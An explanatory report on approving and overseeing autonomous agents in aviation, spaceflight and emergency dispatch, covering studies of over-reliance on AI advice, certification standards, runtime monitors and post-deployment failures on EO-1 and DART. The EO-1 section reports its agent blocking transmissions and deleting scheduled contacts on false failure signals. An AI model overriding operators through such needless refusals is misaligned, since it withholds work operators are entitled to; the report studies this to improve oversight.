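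Explanations are a popular remedy, and most of the astronauts Anderson surveyed wanted them, but they often make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software's verdict was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the verdict, a second could explore charts that explained it, and a third could question a language model about the same explanations.

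| | Verdict only | Charts | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to its verdict when they were wrong and it was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own judgement when they were right and it was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but people who used the chat scored about the same as the 70 percent they would have got by accepting every verdict. They almost always gave up a correct judgement when the software contradicted it. If the software had been wrong more often, this habit could have made them less accurate than people who saw no explanation.

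Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar effect when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Some people saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. They followed the system more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not make the system more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference. Operators could make the same mistake with two spacecraft instruments that agree because they share a faulty source. Written explanations improved accuracy in this study too, but again by making people follow the system more often, not by helping them recognise its errors.

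Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI help improved people's performance, but that explaining the AI's predictions didn't improve it further. Another meta-analysis, covering 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem, and *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which showing sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both findings support the proposal by Angelidis and colleagues that a mapping agent attach its sources to every claim. A paragraph of fluent reasoning would add claims that an analyst could not easily check.

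Showing operators an agent's uncertainty has had mixed results. Research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that people rely less on a language model when it expresses uncertainty. In the Swedish trial, the software marked its choice red when it was confident and orange when it was not. Its confident choices were right 78.5 percent of the time and its uncertain choices 67.4 percent, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often, at 81.7 and 80.3 percent. Following the software only when it was confident would have scored about the same as always following it (71.8 and 72.2 percent), so the colours gave dispatchers little useful guidance. A confidence signal helps most when the person is more accurate than the agent in the cases where the agent is unsure, which testers can check before adding one.

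Training people on an agent's failures can make them too sceptical. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) studied whether examining an AI system's mistakes would help people rely on it sensibly. Across all its groups, participants estimated that the system got about 5.8 of 10 tasks right, when it got 8. They scored 64 percent, but would have scored 80 percent by accepting every answer. Air traffic controllers need training in an agent's strengths as well as its weaknesses, according to *Trustworthy AI*. For a mapping agent, trainers could show analysts a representative sample of its maps, including correct ones, and give the error rate for each type of terrain.

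The last method is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the agent's answer. Research that both *Trusting the Tool* and Mishra and colleagues cite has found that this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Mapping the whole flood again would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but an analyst could judge whether ten random points are flooded before seeing the agent's map. If the agent had mislabelled a fifth of the area, the chance that at least one point fell in the mislabelled part would be 89 percent. If it had mislabelled only 2 percent, perhaps including the one road that ambulances need, the chance would be 18 percent. The analyst should therefore check the most important places as well as the random points.

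This method does not suit the cardiac arrest alerts. Dispatchers were already forming their own judgement as they listened to the caller, and their problem was ignoring correct alerts. Committing to an answer first could make them more attached to it, and would use up some of the 20 seconds the alert could save.

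## Obtaining approval: standards, certification and law

Before an agent starts critical work, somebody usually has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. An aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), decides this for equipment on an airliner. A company that launches a rocket from the United States needs an FAA licence, and at Cape Canaveral it must also satisfy the Space Force, which runs the launch range. NASA's own safety boards judge its spacecraft. A county that wants an agent to answer calls generally approves it by signing the supplier's contract.

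Sometimes no authority has to approve an agent. When an American company sends a private spacecraft to an asteroid, the government reviews its use of radio frequencies and whether the launch would endanger the public, but not whether the software on board makes good decisions. AstroForge could therefore put its agent Solo in command of a spacecraft without showing any authority its test results. That is reasonable while the company risks only its own property, but NASA will have an instrument on the flight and could ask for the results as a customer.

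Fisher and colleagues use the word "certification" only for decisions by an independent body. By that definition, a county's contract and several of the procedures described below are approvals but not certifications.

### How aviation approves ordinary software

Developers of most aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Engineers first assess how bad a failure would be and use that to set the software's level. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

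| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Serious injuries or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Discomfort or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor inconvenience | 26 | No set share of the code |
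| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each requirement, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. They also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and poor sensor data. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code ran during testing. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

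At level A, developers must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a satellite may turn only if

covers_closed ∧ (battery_ok ∨ emergency).

The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | Covers closed | Battery OK | Emergency | May turn | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
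| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Starting point |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Opening the covers changes the result of test 1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | A low battery changes the result of test 1 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | An emergency changes the result of test 3 |

A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so 30 conditions could need as few as 31 tests instead of about a billion. This makes the method practical, but it works only for decisions that a programmer has written down.

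Under DO-178C, aviation authorities accept evidence of careful development instead of a measured failure rate. They want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/T rule a test would need three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years, to show this. Evidence of careful development is indirect, but airliners approved this way have an excellent safety record. However, such evidence does little to reveal a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software pushed their noses down. The software worked as specified, but the specification let it act on data from a single sensor, which was faulty on both flights.

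### Why agents fit this method badly

A planner's code could pass every DO-178C test and still produce dangerous plans, because its behaviour also depends on its model of the spacecraft. Developers would have to verify the model too, as EO-1's problems in flight showed. Aviation engineers also normally have to show that critical software always finishes in time, but a planner searches for an answer, so its running time varies with the problem.

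Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) does not show whether a neural network has been tested adequately. The network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and in a common design the only decision is whether a sum is above zero. One test will usually produce sums on both sides of zero, so it can achieve full coverage. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and engineers don't write requirements for individual weights. A developer could therefore report 100 percent coverage without knowing whether the network would, for example, point a satellite at the sun.

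Once training has ended, many learned controllers, including networks like the one on InnoCube, can give the same output for the same input every time. The difficulty is predicting their output for untested inputs. EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, describes AI as fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other avionics software, but this is misleading for such controllers. Language-model agents, however, usually vary between runs, and a supplier may replace the model behind an agent, which would undermine earlier test results.

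The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint aviation committee in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) describes the problems with existing methods. Its main project is a standard for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The draft concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service.

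EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE listed the end of 2026. After publication, the authorities will still have to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules.

EASA is still writing its general rules on AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had made a first proposal but had not yet responded to the comments, and that requirements for particular fields of aviation would follow. Until general rules exist, an authority can write special conditions for a design that its normal rules do not cover. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, on several such projects. He said that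 early in 2026 EASA might certify an AI system that detects other aircraft, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service. That system has one narrow job, so it is much easier to certify than an agent that plans a flight.

### Letting a rocket destroy itself

Authorities have already approved software that decides alone whether to destroy a stray rocket. Such a rocket could fall on a town, so many rockets carry explosive charges that break open their tanks. For decades, safety officers on the ground watched tracking data and sent the destruct command by radio. In autonomous flight termination, computers on the rocket decide when to fire the charges.

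The software follows rules that engineers load before launch. It repeatedly calculates the impact point, where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment. NASA's work on these systems used several types of rule:

- The impact point must not enter a protected area.
- The impact point must cross a line between two chosen positions before the rocket may continue, which shows that it is on course.
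- Readings such as speed and height must stay within limits for that stage of the flight.
- If navigation data stop arriving, the software works out the shortest time in which the rocket could threaten a protected area, and destroys it if the data have not returned by then.

Suppose the impact point is 20 kilometres from a protected area and could move toward it at no more than 2 kilometres a second. The software can then wait 10 seconds for the data to return, minus the time it needs to fire the charges.

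Human control can fail too. In May 2017, safety officers destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket, which was flying normally, because a contractor's ground equipment had stopped passing on data. A system on the rocket avoids that link but relies on its own sensors, so designers use more than one computer and combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which track movement without any outside signal.

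The FAA's Part 450 rules, which took effect in 2021, limit the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch. If a failure could do enough harm, the rocket needs a flight safety system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. A company would need 2,995 successful tests in a row to show this by testing whole systems. Instead, it tests individual parts under harsher vibration and temperatures than it expects in flight, and calculates the reliability of the whole system. If each of two separate chains of equipment works 97.5 percent of the time, both fail together once in 1,600 launches. This calculation is wrong if the chains share a software error. In August 2025 the president ordered the US transport department to reconsider Part 450, so the numbers may change.

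SpaceX ran its system in shadow mode on Falcon 9 flights before first relying on it in February 2017. Rocket Lab also flew its system in shadow mode before handing over the decision in December 2019. Shadow flights are good at revealing false trips because the right decision on a normal flight is to do nothing. They provide little evidence of whether the system would recognise a stray rocket, so engineers have to test that with simulated failures.

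The flight record also contains much more evidence from healthy rockets than from failing ones. Falcon rockets have made more than 500 launches since the change without the system destroying a healthy one, which puts the rate of such errors below about 0.6 percent per launch. In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full test flight, and the system fired its charges. The decision was correct, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX strengthened and retested the system before the next flight, in November 2023, when the system destroyed the upper stage after the engines had shut down early.

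Approval can also be slow. Rocket Lab planned its first launch from Virginia for 2020, using a termination unit with NASA software. NASA's tests found errors in the software, and the rocket flew in January 2023.

Autonomous termination software is relatively easy to approve. It can take only one drastic action, uses few inputs, and follows rules that engineers can write down and review before each flight. It has no goals of its own and does not learn. Its approval is good evidence that authorities will let software make an irreversible decision, but weak evidence that they could approve a learned agent to make it.

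### Rival proposals for approving agents

When nobody can write down all of an agent's decisions in advance, an authority needs another basis for approval. Fisher and colleagues propose dividing the agent into three layers. In a drone, the reactions layer would keep the aircraft level and steer it around obstacles. The rules layer would make it follow the rules of the air. The principles layer would decide what to do when no rule fits or rules conflict, for example if an engine fails over a crowd and the only safe landing place is in forbidden airspace.

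Each layer needs different evidence. Engineers can test the reactions in simulators and flight, and use formal proofs to check that the agent's decisions obey the rules. The principles are the hardest to assess, because an authority must first decide which harm is worse. The authority could avoid much of this difficulty by approving the drone only where a person can make the hard choices. But the framework assumes that engineers can separate the layers, and a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has no rules layer to examine.

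An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it can be made for any design. British regulators and the armed forces have long used such cases, and the US standard UL 4600 applies the idea to autonomous vehicles. Developers can combine proofs, tests and operating records, and a reviewer can challenge any step. However, developers may set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the dangers because the people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer should therefore be independent and look for reasons why each claim might be false.

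One appealing approach is to license agents in stages, as authorities do with pilots. An American student pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying, a written exam and a flight test for a private licence, and generally 1,500 hours before flying as an airline captain. California similarly issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public.

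The comparison with pilots is weaker than it looks. A flight test lasts only a few hours, but the examiner can rely on the fact that people who land well in a crosswind can also recognise a lorry on the runway. A learned agent may have one ability without the other. Flight hours are also weak evidence by themselves, since 1,500 hours without a failure are compatible with an average of one failure every 500 hours. And if a thousand aircraft carry copies of one agent, they may all make the same mistake on the same foggy day, which a thousand pilots would not. Licensing in stages is still useful because it limits the harm while evidence accumulates, as it did on EO-1.

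Another proposal is to continue certification while the system runs. Approval rests on assumptions, such as a working camera or winds below a certain speed. A monitor would check these assumptions during use and withdraw the agent's permission to operate if one failed. The safety filters and fallback controllers described earlier work similarly, and the standards body ASTM has published a practice, F3269, for using them to limit complex functions on aircraft. An authority can then concentrate on approving the monitor and the fallback, as it does with the software that is allowed to destroy a rocket, but the approval has the same limits as the monitor.

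These proposals can work together, since an assurance case can include a monitor as evidence and an authority can demand a stronger case at each stage of a licence. Assurance cases are the most useful starting point because developers can build them for any kind of agent, even where no authority asks for one.

### An assurance case for a satellite scheduler

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to schedule observations on a satellite for two years. The company's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of damaging the satellite during the mission, and it breaks this into smaller claims.

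| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler seldom issues a dangerous command | Its model contains the flight rules | One failure-free week on the flight testbed | Someone may have missed a rule, and a week is short |
| A separate program blocks dangerous commands | Engineers wrote it from the original documents, not from the scheduler's model | It blocked all 3,000 dangerous test commands | Real dangerous commands may differ from the test ones |
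| Fault protection saves the satellite if both fail | It uses its own sensors | It handled all 300 simulated emergencies | It may share a sensor with the blocking program |
| Staff can switch the scheduler off | The switch does not depend on the scheduler | Drills on the ground and in orbit | Staff have no contact for hours at a time |
| The evidence applies to the software in orbit | The company records every version | The version in orbit matches the tested one | Any update may invalidate the tests |

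The first three rows allow a calculation. A failure-free week is compatible with three dangerous commands a week, or 312 in two years. The blocking program's record is compatible with missing one in 1,000, so about 0.31 dangerous commands might get through. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.31) = 27 percent.

Fault protection might fail in one emergency in 100. If its failures are unrelated to the others, the chance of damage falls to about 0.3 percent, and the claim holds.

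Suppose that 5 percent of the commands the blocking program misses also defeat fault protection, because both rely on the same faulty sensor. Fault protection then fails on about 6 percent of the missed commands, and the chance of damage rises to 1.8 percent. The company can repair its case by finding a second sensor or by extending the testbed run from one week to ten, which would reduce the chance of damage to about 0.2 percent. Each of the three limits has 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 percent.

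From the written case, a reviewer can see that the result depends on a sensor, and the company can see which extra test would help most. A statement that the agent has three layers of protection could easily hide the calculation. The case still contains no number for the missing flight rule, which may be the largest risk, so reviewers who did not build the agent should search for missing rules themselves.

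### Rules for spacecraft

NASA requires that a crewed spacecraft be able to operate autonomously any function whose loss would be catastrophic. In *HR-39*, which explains the requirement, "autonomous" means independent of Earth. Under this guidance, the craft must also protect itself even if the crew cannot act. A simple automatic valve could meet the requirement, which does not call for software that chooses its own goals. NASA's human-rating rules also require that the crew be able to override automation where doing so would not cause a catastrophe.

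NASA says that developers of such software should, among other things, analyse hazards, build in backups, have an independent team check the software, and test recovery from faults. They must achieve 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of safety-critical code, or give an acceptable reason why they cannot. They should also show that the software handles all normal and abnormal scenarios.

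A neural network could meet the coverage target while providing almost no useful evidence, and no planner could meet the demand to test all scenarios. NASA's list has no separate measure for learned behaviour. A safety board would therefore have to decide what evidence could replace the coverage figure, such as a monitor that has itself passed the full set of tests. This freedom is useful, but two boards could reach different decisions about the same network.

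NASA did not have to approve a language model as flight software when it used one to plan Perseverance's drives, because the model stayed on the ground. This makes sense for a job that can wait a day, but not when a craft has to react before Earth can reply.

European space agencies and companies write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its standard on operating spacecraft defines four levels of autonomy, from ground control to pursuing goals on board. EO-1's agent would belong at the highest level. In November 2024 the ECSS published a handbook on machine learning. ECSS handbooks offer non-binding guidance, but a customer such as the European Space Agency can write parts of them into a contract. Developers in Europe therefore have advice on how to qualify a learned system, but no fixed test that it could pass to be approved for flight.

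### Emergency calls under EU law

The EU's AI Act treats some emergency software as high-risk, so its provider must meet extra obligations. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes the relevant category, which includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, or that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or sets their priorities. The category also includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

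The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) gave examples of how to apply this category.

| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Listens to a call and warns the call-taker of signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Finds urgent calls in a queue, leaving the decision to a person | High-risk |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
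| Interprets flood or fire risk in advance so that a commander can place crews | In the category but exempt, because people confirm the assessment |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts floods without any link to dispatch | Not high-risk |

The cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen would be high-risk, even though dispatchers were free to ignore it. The exemption for transcription is more doubtful. If the software omits the word "not" from "she is not breathing", a call-taker who relies on the transcript could make a fatal mistake. The classification also depends on what the provider intends, so an agent intended only to map floods would apparently fall outside the high-risk rules, although responders might use its map to decide where to send boats.

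The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical records, logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and security. It sets no maximum error rate. Technical standards could make these duties more precise, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one harmonised standard on quality management has appeared, and the rest are still in development.

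Providers of most emergency-call systems will assess them internally, with no outside assessment body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. They repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. A provider that replaced the language model in a call-answering agent would probably have to assess the agent again, since the change could affect every answer.

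Some patient-sorting tools also count as medical devices and may need an outside assessment. Two tools that do similar work for a dispatcher could therefore face different scrutiny if the law treats only one as a medical device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for emergency calls and dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public ambulance service could thus install a dispatch tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the rules applied.

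The regulation cites missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. These are good reasons to postpone enforcing vague duties, but callers will have less legal protection in the meantime. A service that buys a tool in 2027 can ask for the documents that the law will later require.

The AI Act applies to aircraft mostly through aviation law. The European Union must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, so EASA's rules will matter more to a manufacturer than the Act itself.

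### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how federal agencies use AI. It sets stricter rules for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions in emergency services is presumed to be high-impact.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to apply minimum practices to such systems or stop using them. They must test a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep human oversight. People affected by its decisions should be able to appeal, where appropriate, and agencies should seek feedback from users and the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, for instance if following it would increase overall risk. The rules do not cover national security systems.

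The agency that wants to use the system also judges whether it complies, so the process is not independent certification. Whether NASA's safety assistant Holy Grail counts as high-impact would depend on how heavily managers relied on its briefings. The rules do not bind the counties and cities that run most 911 centres, or private companies flying their own spacecraft.

### Which agents have a route to approval

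No aviation or space authority has published a general route for certifying a language-model agent to act alone in a safety-critical job. Learned controllers have slightly better prospects of approval, mainly in aviation and only for narrow functions. EU law will cover both kinds of agent in emergency dispatch, but will rely mostly on self-assessment.

| Use | Learned controller | Language-model agent |
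|---|---|---|
| Airliner equipment | Case by case, while general standards take shape | No established route |
| Destroying a stray rocket | No established route; approved systems follow fixed rules | No established route |
| Crewed NASA spacecraft | General software rules, with safety boards judging the evidence | No route of its own |
| Uncrewed spacecraft of space agencies | Each mission's own reviews, with written guidance in Europe | People approve its plans, not the agent |
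| Private spacecraft | No authority approves the agent's decisions | No authority approves the agent's decisions |
| EU emergency dispatch | Usually the provider's own assessment, from December 2027 | Usually the provider's own assessment, from December 2027 |
| US county 911 centre | The county's contract | The county's contract |
| US federal agency | The agency's own checks | The agency's own checks |
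| Crisis maps | The mapping service's quality checks | The same checks; researchers have proposed a staged protocol |

Even if there is no authority for a county to consult, its contract can require the supplier to provide an assurance case and to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Few counties have staff who can judge such a case, so several could share the cost of an independent reviewer.

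## Learning from failures after deployment

Approval depends on evidence that engineers collect before an agent starts work, and the agent's first failures often show which part of that evidence was wrong. The team behind the agent on the EO-1 satellite published detailed accounts that trace each of its failures in orbit from the first warning to the repair.

### Four anomalies on EO-1

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies from 2004 and 2005. Each was discovered when the satellite's data contained a warning or an expected activity did not happen. The engineers then searched the recorded data and the software's logs for the cause.

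| Date | What happened | Cause | Agent's response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | The agent photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska but never analysed the image | A bug in the flight software's time code made a successful processing step look like a failure | The executive blocked the first analysis, and the planner deleted a second one due an hour later | The team proposed checking several records before declaring a failure |
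| 15 July 2004 | The satellite did not start sending its images to Earth | A rule required the right voltage and current before the transceiver was switched on, but the readings are valid only once it is on | The executive blocked the transmission and refused to erase the unsent images | The team removed the rule |
| 31 January 2005 | The agent skipped a scheduled contact | Operators had switched the transceiver on by hand for an extra contact, and the planner's model did not allow it to be switched on twice | The planner deleted the next contact and did not restore it after operators switched the transceiver off | The team removed the rule |
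| 26 February 2005 | The agent told a camera cover to close twice | The processor was too busy to register that the cover had closed | The executive repeated the command | The team proposed checking two readings of the cover's position |

The agent chose the cautious option each time. In July, it refused to erase the recorder, which protected images that had not yet reached Earth. Operators started the transmission by hand.

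Many of the model errors behind the agent's anomalies escaped testing because the simulators also contained wrong assumptions. The ground testbed had no transceiver, so it always reported the voltage and current of one that was already on. The rule that could never be met in orbit was therefore met in every test, and running more tests on the same testbed would not have revealed the error. Engineers can look for such mistakes by switching off each simulated part and checking that its readings change.

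The proposed repair for the camera cover may not have worked, because if the processor was too busy to register one reading, it could have been too busy to register a second. Waiting longer before declaring a failure would deal with the delay directly. Repeating the command did no harm because closing a closed cover has no effect, but an agent that repeated a thruster burn after a false failure report could put a spacecraft in the wrong orbit.

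### When removing a rule is a sound repair

A rule that causes a false alarm may also prevent real accidents, so engineers should find out which hazard it guards against before they delete it. The January rule seems to have guarded against very little. Tran and colleagues called its removal "not ideal" but judged that removing it posed no risk to the satellite. The removal allowed operators to make unscheduled contacts.

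But the removal did not change how the planner responded to temporary changes. The planner had deleted a later contact as soon as it detected the transceiver in an unexpected state, although that state lasted only until the operators had finished. Another manual change could have had a similar effect on a different activity. The team began work on a planner that would delay resolving a conflict until necessary, but did not use it on EO-1.

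The July rule had the sensible purpose of stopping the satellite from using a transceiver with the wrong voltage or current. Removing it let the transmissions go ahead but also removed the check. This was reasonable as a quick repair, but a better permanent one would have kept the protection by checking the readings after switching the transceiver on and before sending any data.

Chien and colleagues describe a more serious anomaly in their lessons from the project. In November 2003 the data recorder switched off near the end of an image while the satellite was out of contact. The processor had been 80 percent busy at this stage on the ground, but it was 100 percent busy in orbit. The overload delayed a routine task that works through the memory, and when the delay exceeded eight seconds, fault protection switched off the recorder. The team changed this safeguard in the flight software so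 that it only logs an error.

The repair was sound because the task has a whole day to work through the memory, so a short pause does not matter. But it did not reduce the load on the processor, and 15 months later another overload caused the false alarm about the camera cover. The team was still looking for the cause of that overload when it published its account.

### What to test again after a change

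The EO-1 team planned to test every version of the software exhaustively in simulation. This was invaluable for the early versions, but for later ones it took months and revealed little, so the team began to test only what had changed. A release in January 2005 exposed a weakness in this approach. Its new routine for summarising science data wrote results into the planner's memory. The planner later crashed during a quiet period, and the satellite returned to normal control from the ground.

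A test that checked only the summaries could easily have missed the damage to the planner. The engineers could not reproduce the crash on the ground and found its cause by reading the changed code. After a change, engineers should therefore retest everything the changed part can affect. If programs share memory, a change to one can affect all of them, so engineers should also run the whole system briefly alongside the targeted tests.

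After both serious anomalies, the team agreed in advance which checks to make and when to resume flying if they found nothing. It allowed itself three weeks in 2003 and two weeks in 2005, when the agent had already taken 800 images successfully. With no failures, 800 images would support an upper limit of about 0.4 percent on the failure rate, but most of them came from earlier versions and were weak evidence about the new release. A time limit was still defensible on EO-1 because fault protection had kept the satellite safe. In 2003 the team also planned to repeat the test over a ground station, so engineers would have live data if the recorder switched off again.

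The effort a repair takes can also influence which one engineers choose. Changing a model meant sending a small file and restarting the agent, whereas a full release took three weeks to upload and days to check. Patching the code risked introducing new errors. Deleting a rule from a model was therefore one of the easiest repairs, which is a good reason to ask someone outside the team to review each deletion.

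### How a correction led to the DART collision

In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft struck the satellite it was meant to approach. The mission failed partly because of a change that nobody had tested properly. NASA's published investigation summary explains why the spacecraft's navigation data stayed wrong for the whole flight.

DART's software continually estimated the craft's position and speed and compared the estimate with sensor readings. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again from the speed reading of its main satellite-navigation receiver. That reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to about 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. The estimate drifted again, and the software restarted it about every three minutes throughout the mission. Each time, the thrusters fired to correct errors that did not exist.

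The investigators identified several decisions that together made this possible:

- The team knew about the receiver's error but never put the correction into the software.
- Most of the team did not know that the software used the receiver's speed reading after a restart, so the people who built the simulator had no reason to include the error.
- The specification required the software to tolerate speed errors of up to 2 metres per second, but it could not cope with 0.6.
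- Late in development, engineers corrected a missing unit conversion in a simulation. This led them to change a setting that controlled how far the software trusted its own estimate over its sensors. To keep to the launch date, they did not test the new setting on the flight hardware and software.

The investigators showed that the old setting would have broken the cycle of restarts. Correcting the simulation was right, but it led to a change in flight software that needed its own tests. The investigators also concluded that the mishap would not have happened if any one of its immediate causes had been absent, so a proper test of the new setting could have saved the mission.

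Operators noticed irregular navigation during the first eight hours and then saw DART using too much fuel. They could not intervene because its designers, aiming to demonstrate autonomy, had given it no way to receive commands. DART ended its 24-hour mission after about 11 hours because its software calculated that it was almost out of fuel, although about 30 percent remained. It had hit the satellite nearly four minutes earlier. It met none of the 14 requirements for working close to the satellite, and the mission cost $110 million instead of the proposed $47 million. AstroForge's plan to fly Autonomy-1 without ground commands would also leave its engineers unable to intervene.

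The DART investigators recommended checking simulators as rigorously as the flight software they test. They also wanted fault analyses to include parts that work badly as well as parts that stop working. The mission's analysts had considered a receiver that failed completely, but not one that kept giving a slightly wrong speed.

### When two automated satellites avoid each other

DART had to avoid one satellite that was not manoeuvring. In low orbit, automated satellites from different companies now have to avoid each other, and a manoeuvre that is safe for one may be dangerous if the other also moves. If two satellites are due to meet at the same altitude and each climbs by a kilometre, they will still meet at the same altitude. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues write in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that a very similar situation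 led to the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and a Russian Cosmos satellite, which created a large amount of debris.

Each satellite in SpaceX's Starlink network recalculates its path about every ten minutes and checks it against data on nearby objects. The satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day, according to a report SpaceX (2026) filed with the US communications regulator. They move when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, or when an object is due to pass too close. The industry's usual threshold is 1 in 10,000. The lower threshold makes sense for a large network, because an operator that ignored 10,000 approaches, each with a risk just under 1 in 10,000, would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one collision.

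The number of collision-avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites is a poor measure of how dangerous low orbit has become, because it also depends on how many satellites SpaceX has and on its threshold for manoeuvring. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports that the number rose from 148,696 in the previous six months. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, De Selding pointed out that SpaceX had lowered its threshold during an earlier period, which made the trend hard to interpret.

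Operators prevent conflicting manoeuvres mainly by agreeing who will move. Under an agreement between SpaceX and NASA, Starlink satellites always give way, and NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. With operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees that the other satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision well before the closest approach and Starlink is responsible nearer the time, so Starlink can still move if the other satellite doesn't.

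These agreements work less well when both satellites make decisions at short notice, because each may act before it receives the other's plan. SpaceX and NASA designed a service that quickly compares planned paths and records which side has accepted responsibility. NASA reported that one of its four Starling satellites accepted responsibility through this service, planned its own manoeuvre and avoided a Starlink satellite. This shows that software can handle the handover of responsibility, but one case is almost no evidence of how often it would fail.

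The service also depends on operators sharing their plans. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* summarises a note that SpaceX published in October 2026. In October 2025 a satellite that was due to pass a Starlink at 9 kilometres manoeuvred without warning, which cut the expected distance to 57 metres. SpaceX's tracking detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink moved away. In August 2026 the warning came only 30 minutes before the close approach. Another Starlink had no time to use its engines, so it turned edge-on to present the smallest target, and the two satellites passed 134 metres apart.

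SpaceX says that only about half of the roughly 650 manoeuvring satellites Starlink encountered in 2026 shared their planned paths. It also counted about 164,000 approaches in six months that came less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre, though most may have been harmless. These are one company's figures about its competitors, and few operators publish comparable data. UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches* reports that the problem mostly concerns Chinese and Russian satellites, but that some American, European and Japanese operators don't share their plans either.

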